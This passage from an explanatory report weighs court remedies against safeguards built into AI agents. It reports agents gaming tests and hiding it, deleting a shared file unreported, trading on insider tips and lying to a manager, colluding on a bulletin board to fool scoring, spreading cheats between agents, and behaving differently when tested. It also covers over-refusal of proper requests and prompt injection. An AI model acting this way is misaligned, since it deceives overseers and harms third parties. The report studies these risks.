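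The architecture is a proposal and has no field results. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a formal model of possible attacks among their open questions. They also name participants outside the framework as one of its limits. An unregistered agent could ignore the system unless banks, email providers and other services refused to deal with it.

Companies already sell narrower controls. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated area of a computer and can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. This would have been useful in the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not stop an agent that stays inside its isolated area from emailing the wrong person.

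### How often agents break rules in tests

Most evidence on whether agents respect limits comes from tests of reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, an agent asked to write a program that sorts any list might write one that contains only the answers to the examiner's test lists. This cheating doesn't necessarily hurt a third party, but it is relevant because an agent that breaks a rule to raise its test score might also break one to collect more debts.

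On December 1, 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 reward-hacking scenarios. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, in 11 software environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

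One scenario closely resembles the archive example. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The best models may be closer than their scores suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. The four models whose weights anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. This is a particular concern because their developers can't watch or correct copies that run on other people's machines. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

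In cyber tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, all five leading models broke explicit rules without any prompt encouraging them to cheat. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent to confess. Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026 that some agents in a British evaluation also took unauthorized actions online (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

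An attacker may still manipulate an agent that behaves well on its own. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's injection test, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's had the best results on cheating, so doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other.

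People also attack models directly. In a public competition in November 2026, Gray Swan recorded 5.7 million attempts to get models to misbehave, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate against the most resistant model was 0.3%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding against that model within about 230 tries, which software can make quickly.

### When a task rewards breaking the law

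Fewer tests measure whether an agent will break the law to do well at a task. In 2023 researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money. It received an inside tip and a reminder that trading on such tips was illegal. It often traded on the tip anyway and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

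*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li et al., December 2025) reported a broader test of 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios. In each, an agent could improve its performance figures by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. Some versions of the instructions effectively ordered the violation, and others only gave the agent a target to meet. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the 12 models fell between 30% and 50%.

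This is closer to the collection agency's situation than a coding test is, because a manager who rewards the agent for money recovered creates the same pressure. But the scenarios mix breaches of law with breaches of ethics and company policy, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. The results show that an agent can break the law to meet a target, but not how often current agents do.

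### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that follow rules when working alone may break them in a group. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents had to write short programs, but one of the tests that checked each program was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could submit correct work and fail, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code to fool the test.

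When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams where they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the checking system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same model and the same instructions not to cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats (34%) cheated themselves. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After-the-fact law has the same problem on a larger scale, because agents can learn from a violation even when it is caught.

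Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

When the honest agents posted warnings that named the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the old one's notes. The record for the new problem was empty in all of these cases, so clearing it is not enough. An operator could limit the spread more by starting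 a new agent for each task.

The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't establish a failure rate of zero, since a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than one of OpenAI's.

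All the tasks were programming problems that no program could pass without cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many collection agents would copy a false notice. The Hugging Face incident does show that agents can share forbidden methods outside experiments designed to study such sharing. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the scoring system.

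### Twenty failures a day

Even a very reliable safeguard will fail regularly if an agent acts often enough. If it lets through one harmful action in every 100,000 actions, an agent system that takes 2 million actions a day will take 20 harmful ones a day, or 7,300 a year.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm and on what would happen without the safeguard. In the earlier example of 2,000 mistakes a day at $40 each, a safeguard that let through 20 would reduce the daily harm from $80,000 to $800. Few human organizations of that size make so few mistakes. But if each failure destroyed someone's only copy of a file or revealed a diagnosis, 7,300 people a year would suffer a harm that no court could undo.

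Rare failures are also harder to notice. Suppose one mistake in 10,000 leads to a complaint that reaches somebody who can act. An agent that makes 2,000 mistakes a day will produce such a complaint about every five days. If a safeguard cuts the mistakes to 20 a day, the wait averages 500 days. Harm then accumulates much more slowly, but the people responsible may believe for more than a year that the safeguard never fails.

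A second safeguard that independently catches 99 of every 100 failures would reduce 20 failures a day to one every five days, but another copy of the same model may miss all 20. Vaid's experiments also show that agents that start out making independent choices can begin to copy one another's violations. Failures could then still average 20 a day but occur in clusters, with months of none followed by thousands in an afternoon.

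The calculation also requires a failure rate per action, whereas most tests measure how often an agent fails when a scenario tempts it to. To get from one to the other, suppose that one action in 1,000 offers such a temptation. The agent system then faces 2,000 tempting situations a day. If Gray Swan's rates applied unchanged to each of them, the models would produce these results:

| Model | Rate of cheating in the test | Failures per day |
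|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 82 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 160 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1,018 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1,256 |

If only one action in a million offered a temptation, even the worst model in the table would average little more than one failure a day. The number of failures therefore depends as much on how often an agent meets temptation in ordinary work as on its test score, and nobody has published a good estimate of that frequency.

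### Why test results do not carry over to ordinary use

The table is an illustration, not a forecast, because tests differ from ordinary work in several ways, some of which raise the failure rate and others lower it. Testers choose situations in which cheating is possible and useful, whereas most everyday actions, such as opening a file or looking up an address, offer no reason to cheat. A test also counts a whole run, which may contain hundreds of actions, as one failure. Applying the test's rate to every action would greatly exaggerate the danger.

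Other differences make the tests too reassuring. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An agent may follow the rules only as long as it can find an honest solution. Operators tend to give agents harder work as they improve, so a low rate of cheating on today's tasks may not last.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. MIRI's overview cites a March 2026 Anthropic report on an earlier Claude model that did this during a test of web research. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, it will behave worse in ordinary use than in the laboratory. Vaid found that agents may also act differently when they work with other agents. Jenkins and colleagues call for tests under conditions that resemble real deployment.

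Measured rates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly testers look for it. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found cheating in 0.3% of the records it examined. Another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and Kouremetis, who cites both, found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. Differences in models, permissions and counting methods explain part of the gap. NIST cautions that its figures show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model's behavior. AISI likewise treats its results as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

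Reports from ordinary use can't show how often agents fail. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 accounts of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the accounts, and people are more likely to post when an agent deletes a database than when it works normally. The collection also doesn't count the times agents acted without trouble, which are needed to calculate a failure rate. It misses harm that people don't know an agent caused, such as a false bill.

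An operator could measure the rate of harmful actions directly by checking a random sample of its agents' actions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 100,000 is harmful, it would need to check about 300,000 actions and find none harmful. A system that takes 2 million actions a day produces that many in under four hours. At two minutes per action, checking them would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. The checkers would also need to know facts such as which Maria Lopez owed the money.

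## What goes wrong when protection is automatic

A safeguard can also fail by stopping harmless actions. Suppose the agent system that takes 2 million actions a day has a built-in check that stops 99% of the 2,000 harmful actions but also refuses 1% of the proper ones. If each action concerns a different person, the check wrongly turns away about 20,000 people a day. About ten in every eleven refusals are mistakes, because proper actions are so much more common than harmful ones.

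If each harmful action does $40 of harm, the check prevents about $79,000 of harm a day, or roughly $4 for each wrongful refusal. If the average person wrongly refused loses more than $4 in time, money or opportunity, the check does more harm than it prevents. Cutting wrongful refusals to one proper action in 10,000 would raise this break-even point to about $400. A check that prevents irreversible harm, such as the leak of a diagnosis, can justify many more wrongful refusals.

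### The people turned away

Suppose the collection agency discovers its mistake and tells the agent to refund everyone who paid a debt they did not owe. The retired teacher shares a name and birth year with another person on the list, so the agent holds the refund to avoid paying the wrong person. The teacher still believes the bill was real and has no reason to complain. A withheld refund is also harder to notice than an overcharge because it does not appear on a bank statement.

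Customers are in a stronger position than strangers because they can see when an agent refuses their request, and they can rephrase it or switch to a competitor. The operator loses business if too many leave, which gives it a reason to reduce wrongful refusals that doesn't apply to strangers. In the teacher's case the agency has the opposite incentive, because it keeps the $180 for as long as the agent holds the refund.

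Correlated errors also make refusals worse. If five landlords each wrongly reject 1% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is one in 10 billion. If all five use agents built on one model, that chance could be as high as one in 100. The rejected applicant may also have no legal claim, since landlords can legally turn people down for many reasons.

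### Laws that people expect to break sometimes

A check that made no factual mistakes could still cause trouble by applying every law every time. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and that officers would use discretion. In their earlier experiment, an automated system could have issued a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets in a one-hour trip. The route never had more than two police cars, and often had none.

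The economist Peter Van Doren suggests in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* that strict laws with limited enforcement might be "optimal hypocrisy". The speed limit on a Maryland highway he describes is 55 miles per hour, and a driver who obeyed it would risk a collision from behind, which could also hurt other people. Hartzog and colleagues cite a similar example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a self-driving car stops suddenly at a small branch because going around it would mean crossing a double yellow line, and the driver behind crashes into the car.

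People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, according to Lawfare's proceedings of the workshop on law-following AI, which use traffic cameras as examples. Zurich scrapped a speed camera on one street after it had issued millions in fines, and AI cameras in the English counties of Devon and Cornwall caught 590 people without seat belts. The seat belt case is weak evidence against strict enforcement, since a driver can easily wear a belt on every trip and doing so saves lives, whereas nobody can keep a car at exactly the legal speed for an hour.

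### How disobedience changes the law

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, objects more broadly that a rule becomes harder to change when technology enforces it perfectly. His example is blasphemy laws, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and a number have since repealed. Until repeal, an AI agent that obeyed every law still on the books would have refused to print a banned joke.

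Custers compares this process to evolution. Violations and lenient decisions show legislators and judges how a different rule would work, much as mutations give natural selection variants to select from. He accepts that most violations, like most mutations, do no good, and he does not propose that citizens should have a right to break the law. He wants to protect discretion, mainly that of police officers, prosecutors and judges.

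He expects technology to weaken that discretion in two ways. Authorities with few staff have to concentrate on serious offenses, but automation removes that limit, so trivial cases get the same treatment as serious ones. Courts also see fewer disputes, because people may not notice that software has restricted them, may think a challenge is hopeless, or may not know whom to sue.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports Hartzog's view that perfect prevention of violations is even more problematic than perfect enforcement. Custers imagines a man caught speeding because his wife is in labor. He could contest the ticket, and a court could excuse him. If his car had prevented him from speeding, he would have had no ticket to contest, and she might have given birth on the road.

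The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how automatic protection could keep courts from settling unclear law. An agent designed to avoid anything that might be illegal would have obeyed Amazon's warning, so the Ninth Circuit would have had no case to decide, and shoppers would have lost a service that appears to be lawful. American courts sometimes let people challenge a law before they break it, but usually only if they face a credible threat of enforcement, which may not exist if only software still applies an old rule.

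This objection has less force against a refusal to commit fraud or leak medical records. Nobody needs to send 40,000 false debt notices to test whether the law should permit them. The objection is also weaker when people can act without the agent, as when a writer types out a blasphemous joke that the agent rejected. It is stronger when they can't, as when an agent controls the only gate to a train and refuses to let a passenger through.

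### Choices hidden in a simple rule

Programmers have to make decisions even when they automate a speed limit. In the experiment behind the 500 tickets, researchers gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed during an hour's commute and asked each to write a program to issue tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*. The programmers had to decide whether a minute of continuous speeding was one offense or dozens, and whether to ignore small excesses, which hills could cause even when the car's cruise control was set correctly.

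Robohub also reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive under their own programs, all but one said no. The other said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

An AI agent faces the same choice between the letter and the purpose of a rule, but for far more laws. If a debt notice gives a balance that is wrong by one cent, an agent that follows the letter of the debt collection statute blocks it, while one that follows the statute's purpose probably sends it. Judges disagree about which approach is right. A developer's choice between them applies to every copy of the model, whereas each judge decides only the cases in one courtroom.

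The developer also has to decide how much risk of illegality an agent should accept. Suppose a letter is worth $20 if it is lawful and does $180 of harm if it isn't. Sending it does more good than harm on average only if the chance it is illegal is below 10% (0.9 × $20 = 0.1 × $180). If an illegal letter could do $20,000 of harm, the limit drops to about 0.1%. A single threshold for every task will therefore block harmless letters or allow dangerous ones.

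Agents work across borders, so they also need a rule for choosing which country's law to follow. An agent that followed the strictest law anywhere would refuse to write a joke about religion for a reader in Ireland, which has repealed its blasphemy law, because other countries still punish such jokes. If it followed only the law of its operator's country, it could help the operator break the law where the victim lives.

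Some of these choices emerge from training rather than from anyone's decision. Lawfare gives the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might refuse a man's request and grant an identical one from a woman. This could breach discrimination law, but the pattern would not be visible in any single refusal.

### Mistakes without a record

Perplexity could appeal Judge Chesney's order because it knew who had made the decision and why, but a tenant can't appeal when an agent drops their application without telling them.

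American welfare agencies had this problem long before modern AI agents. Programmers wrote incorrect rules into benefits software, usually by mistake, and the software cut people's payments without explaining why. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that recipients struggled to challenge these decisions because the systems kept no audit trail showing the reasons for them.

A language model can write an explanation for every refusal, but the explanation may not give the real reason. In the Apollo Research test, for example, GPT-4 gave a false account of its insider trade. A more dependable record would contain the information the agent had, the rule it applied and the action it took. A reviewer could then rerun the case with one fact changed, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the result changed.

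### Flexible judgment

Supporters of built-in protection can reply that compliance need not be rigid. Hartzog and colleagues wrote in 2015 about systems that always gave the same answer to the same input and could not consider circumstances. An agent like the one O'Keefe and colleagues propose could ignore the one-cent error or drive around the branch.

Flexibility helps with unusual cases, but people can also exploit it. A driver who is late for a meeting can tell the car that his wife is in labor. A police officer can look at the passenger seat, but an agent that handles requests by text often has only the user's word. Flexible judgment may also give two people with the same case different answers. Flexibility works best when the agent can check the facts that would justify an exception.

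### Sending doubtful cases to people

Hartzog and colleagues propose keeping some human inefficiency in automated enforcement. They divide the process into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that whoever automates one of these stages should keep people in another. An Iowa City ordinance does this by barring automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer is present, witnesses the violation and personally issues the ticket.

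Human review can catch many errors. In Modesto, California, a police officer checked about 40 red-light camera cases each morning and threw out about 20% of them, for example because a large vehicle had blocked the view. The work took a few hours; assuming three, that is four and a half minutes per case. At that pace, checking the agent system's 22,000 daily refusals would take about 1,650 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 people. Referring cases to lawyers would cost even more.

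Large numbers of cases also make reviewers less careful. Hartzog and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even when one suspects a fault. People can also start to ignore the computer. Custers notes that police license plate readers produce so many alerts that officers often turn them off. If ten refusals in eleven are mistakes, a tired reviewer may start reversing all of them, which would let the 1,980 harmful actions through.

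When there are millions of cases, referring them to people therefore can't protect each person unless the agent refers very few. Referral can still help find faults. Two people could check a random sample of 200 refusals in a day, and they would find that about 180 were wrong. If most of those had the same cause, such as shared names, the operator could fix it for everyone.

Human discretion also has drawbacks. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that police officers have used discretion to stop drivers because of their race, and that automatic enforcement could reduce such stops. Custers suggests a compromise he calls "comply or explain", in which an officer can depart from a rule but must give a reason. Software would record the reasons so that similar cases get similar treatment. An operator could use the same method for employees who overrule an agent.

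### Appeals and corrections

An operator can log each refusal and let the person appeal. Automatic copyright filters on video sites often remove lawful material, and at the 2013 conference the legal scholar Harry Surden concluded from them that appealing should be as easy as the takedown. For the teacher, that would mean a message that the agent has held a refund, with a simple way to confirm her identity.

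Most people would probably still not respond. If 3% appealed, which is the share of people who file a claim after an emailed class action notice, the operator would receive about 600 appeals a day and hear nothing from the other 19,400 people. Six reviewers working at the Modesto officer's pace could handle that many. But if they decided each appeal and left the faulty rule in place, they would repeat the Robodebt tribunal's failure. A successful appeal has to trigger a search for everyone the agent refused for the same reason.

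Logging creates a privacy problem too. A file of everyone whose request looked illegal would interest the police, employers and thieves, and most of the people in it would have done nothing wrong. The operator can delete the records after a few months, but then anyone who discovers the refusal later cannot prove it.

A single correction can fix every copy running on the developer's servers, but only after somebody finds the mistake, and it doesn't by itself compensate the people already turned away.

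A correction can also let more harm through. Suppose the developer makes the check less sensitive, so that it wrongly refuses 0.1% of proper actions instead of 1% but stops only 90% of harmful ones instead of 99%. Each day, about 18,000 fewer people are turned away and 180 more harmful actions succeed. At $40 each, those actions add $7,200 of harm, so the change is worthwhile if the average wrongful refusal costs more than 40 cents. But the harm falls on third parties, while many of the people who gain are customers. A company that listens mainly to its customers will be tempted to relax the check too far.

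### Speed limits that a driver can override

New cars in the European Union already have a legal limit built in. Intelligent speed assistance works out the local speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both, and responds when the driver exceeds it. It became mandatory for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*.

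The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets manufacturers choose between warning the driver and holding the car's speed down. Warnings can be sound, vibration or resistance in the accelerator pedal. The driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car is started. In cars that cut engine power at the limit, the driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* by ETSC, a road safety group. ETSC considers systems that cut engine power the most effective type.

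The regulation sets public rules for several choices that an AI developer might make privately. Manufacturers may allow a tolerance of up to 3%, so the warning in a 100 km/h zone can start at 103 km/h. The system must detect the country or let the driver select it. If limits differ between regions of a country, it may use the more common one. When the system can only estimate the limit, it must show a question mark beside any number it displays. It must not keep records of speeding incidents beyond what it needs to function or what other vehicle rules require.

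The system makes enough mistakes to need an override. To win approval, it has to show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test. The British testing organization Thatcham Research instead counted how often three cars responded correctly when the limit changed. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports the results for the best and worst:

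| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG passed the official standard but got about one in four speed limit changes wrong. A long stretch of highway with a constant limit raises a car's score by distance but tests very little. Tests of AI agents can mislead in the same way if most of the actions they count are easy. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 miles per hour. A car that strictly enforced a mistaken limit of 5 miles per hour on a highway could kill someone.

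Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* notes that an incorrect limit can be dangerous if it is too high and can frustrate drivers if it is too low. Thatcham worries that frustrated drivers will turn the system off. If they do, they also lose the protection of its correct warnings.

The evidence that speed assistance works is strongest for versions that physically limit acceleration. *ISA best practices* (2026), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites an evaluation of New York City's vehicles as evidence that such systems substantially reduce speeding. Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, studied 13 commercial fleets, most of which found that the technology could meaningfully reduce speeding. But the city and the fleets chose to install it and can tell their employees to leave it on, so the results don't show how much a warning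 will slow a private driver who can turn it off.

Drivers may also become complacent and treat the limit as safe in any weather. But in a Dutch simulator study, drivers with speed assistance still slowed down in fog and heavy traffic, according to eDriving's *Report finds drivers continue to adapt their speed*.

Public acceptance depends on how strongly the system intervenes. In a 2025 survey described in IIHS's *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* (2026), more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept warnings, but only about half would accept a car that slowed itself. The European regulation also required manufacturers to report how much people drive with the system on and how often they override it. AI developers could collect the same figures for their agents. If employees override a refusal 95% of the time, then probably either the refusal is a mistake or they have stopped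 reading it.

An override suits cars better than many AI agents. A driver who ignores the speed limit risks a fine and may be hurt in a crash, and the police can still enforce the law. A manager who overrides an agent's refusal to write to both women named Maria Lopez risks much less, and the woman who owes nothing may pay $180. The operator could let one employee overrule a refusal when a mistake would harm only the company, and require a second person's approval when it would harm a stranger. It could also make each override expire at the end of the task, as the car's does at the end of the journey, so that one exception does not become permanent.

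## Whether the weakness of after-the-fact law moves the duty into the system

Every way of protecting third parties makes mistakes, so the mistakes of built-in protection do not by themselves rule it out. The slowness of courts shows that people need protection before an agent acts or while it is acting, but it does not show that the agent has to provide that protection. Similarly, if a town's fire engine takes an hour to arrive, the town needs better protection from fire, but the delay does not determine whether it should install sprinklers, require fireproof walls or build a second fire station.

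Moving the duty into the system could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own support: that developers have a moral duty to build protection into their systems, that the law should require them to do so, or that AI agents should have legal duties of their own.

The moral claim depends least on the weakness of after-the-fact law, because the collection agency should try not to frighten strangers with false bills even if courts could hear every case within an hour. Slow courts make the duty more pressing, because the companies that build and run the agent may be the only ones able to prevent the harm. But a moral duty restrains only companies that take it seriously. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Dario Amodei's warning that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if the others behave safely.

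The legal claim needs more support than the moral one, because many moral duties would make bad laws. Parents ought to be patient with their children, but no sensible legislature would fine them for losing their temper. To require built-in protection, legislators need a rule that companies can follow and officials can check. They also need reason to expect the rule to prevent more harm than it causes through wrongful refusals and expense.

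Anyone who wants agents to have legal duties must also explain why a duty on the developer would not be enough.

### Checking developers and designing agents

Ramakrishnan doubts that lawsuits can protect people well enough, as do O'Keefe and colleagues, but they emphasize different problems and remedies. Ramakrishnan worries mainly that the threat of liability can discourage companies from investigating dangers that only they can find. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check that work before anyone is hurt. In a paper with Dean Ball, he describes possible rules ranging from disclosure requirements to the intensive supervision that governments apply to nuclear plants.

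Finding independent experts may be hard. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading outside testing organizations. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these experts still have money invested in their old employers, as well as friends there.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about cases where lawsuits offer little protection. Victims may not detect an agent's lawbreaking or be able to prove that it caused their loss, a company may have no assets to pay damages, and legal immunities often protect governments. They would therefore require agents to reach a minimum score on a test of law-following before being deployed in some high-stakes roles.

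Ramakrishnan is an author of both proposals. They are compatible, since a regulator could check whether a developer had made its agent law-following, but neither implies the other. For example, an outside expert might tell a developer to keep an agent off the internet, which would protect strangers without changing how the agent makes decisions.

### The AI prison warden

O'Keefe and colleagues make their case for government agents with an invented example. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the prison pharmacy to stop the medicine. The prisoner calls a lawyer to try to get an emergency court order, but the lawyer can't return the call until the next day, and the damage becomes permanent.

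If a human warden deceives medical staff with a forged note, the prisoner can sue under a federal civil rights statute that applies to any "person" who violates constitutional rights while exercising state power. The state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same note, the statute does not apply to it because it is not a "person." The state is immune from suit, and the medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, so simply replacing the warden with software leaves the prisoner with nobody to sue.

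The example may slightly overstate the problem. The prisoner could try to sue the officials who put the agent in charge, but would probably have to prove that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. A legislature could also let victims sue the state directly over its agents' conduct, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest Congress do for the federal government.

Money would not restore the prisoner's eyesight. An agent that refused to forge the note would have prevented the loss, but so would a pharmacy system that accepted prescription changes only from the doctor's own account. The example is therefore good evidence that agents can create a gap in the law, but weaker evidence that protection has to be built into the agent.

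The state could also keep a human warden. O'Keefe and colleagues don't rule this out, but they give several reasons for letting governments use AI agents. Citizens would benefit from more efficient services, officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and foreign governments may use agents anyway. The last two matter much more for an intelligence agency than for a prison.

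They are less sure what to require of private companies. Making every developer prove that its agent is safe could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. Strict limits on who may have a powerful agent could also create risks. They suggest milder rules for companies, such as requiring them to disclose which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them. The collection agency has no immunity from lawsuits, so the case for regulating its agent depends mostly on how few of its victims would sue.

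### Holmes's bad man and Hart's internal point of view

O'Keefe and colleagues also take from the philosophy of law a more general reason for wanting agents to follow the law. In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. advised anyone who wanted to know what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about what will happen to him. At a red light on an empty road at night, he looks for a camera and a police car, and drives on if he sees neither.

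The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought this left out the way many people treat rules. A driver who takes what he called the "internal point of view" stops because the light is red. The driver treats the rule as a reason to act and as a standard for judging other drivers, but need not think it is morally right.

The AI henchman resembles the bad man, except that it considers penalties for its principal instead of itself. Hidden harm, missing evidence and victims who don't sue each reduce q, the chance of having to pay, which makes the henchman more willing to break the law but makes no difference to a law-following agent.

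*Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen, 2022), an earlier blog post that O'Keefe signed with his first name, makes a related argument. An agent can reduce its principal's expected liability by avoiding detection, but this does not make an illegal act legal. To estimate the likely penalty, the agent must first work out whether the act is illegal. Since it needs that legal judgment anyway, the developer might as well design it to obey the judgment directly.

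This is the best reason to think that, when courts are weak, building protection into the agent is better than increasing penalties. The agent only has to behave like someone who accepts the rules. It doesn't have to believe in the law, or have any beliefs at all.

However, the company that chooses the design may itself be a bad man in Holmes's sense. Suppose a henchman would bring in $1 million more a year than a law-following agent and would cost the agency $200,000 a year in judgments. An agency that cares only about money will choose the henchman. Built-in protection therefore moves the incentive problem from the agent's many decisions to the company's choice of design. That still helps, because an inspector can examine one design much more easily than 2 million actions a day.

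### Lessons from companies and governments

Companies, like AI systems, are artificial, and the law controls them with more than fines and lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors violate their duty to the company if they deliberately make it break the law, and they must also watch for violations by others. People who break certain laws can lose the right to run a publicly traded company.

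These measures act on a company from within, but they work largely because directors can lose money and careers, which an AI agent doesn't have. The measures also fail often enough that companies still need outside control. Knight Capital's compliance department, for example, concluded that the firm met the SEC's rule on automatic checks. The comparison with companies supports using internal and external controls together, but gives little support to relying on internal controls alone.

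The comparison with government is stronger. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have some right to refuse them. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a would-be dictator needs help from soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If obedient AI agents replaced those people, the public would lose a protection that works before any court gets involved.

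The same is true, on a smaller scale, of the collection agency. A clerk might have objected to writing to two women when at most one of them owed money. An agent that sends both letters without objecting removes a safeguard that nobody had to design. The argument for building a refusal into the agent would hold even if courts were fast, because the refusal replaces a check that human workers already provided.

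### Legal duties for agents

The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that demanding lawful behavior from an AI is currently as meaningless as demanding it from a cow, because no law applies to either. The Ninth Circuit relied on a similar distinction when it treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool and the shopper as the person who accessed Amazon.

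A court could avoid the problem by asking whether the agent's act would have been illegal if a human had done it. O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach" and gives three reasons for preferring actual duties:

- Comparisons with humans may break down when an agent makes copies of itself, deals with hundreds of people at once or erases its own memory.
- The comparison cannot work for a law that applies only to AI. For example, a human could not break a rule requiring agents to disclose that they are software.
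- Some scholars want companies to pay for their agents' wrongs as employers pay for their employees'. An employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a wrong, and an agent without duties cannot commit one.

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but no rights. The law already does roughly the reverse with young children, protecting them while imposing few duties on them. They imagine a knife that could perceive an impending murder and retract its blade. They argue that it would seem reasonable to require the knife to do so, and that an agent that can reason about the law is like that knife.

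Many laws also depend on what a person knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislators could drop that requirement in versions written for AI agents. An agent would then violate a ban on deceptive business practices by making a false statement to get someone's money, whether or not it knew the statement was false.

Some critics fear that blaming AI agents would let companies escape blame. One reply is that developers and users would have a duty to make sure their agents obey the law. A legislature can also reject the excuse, as California did when it barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own.

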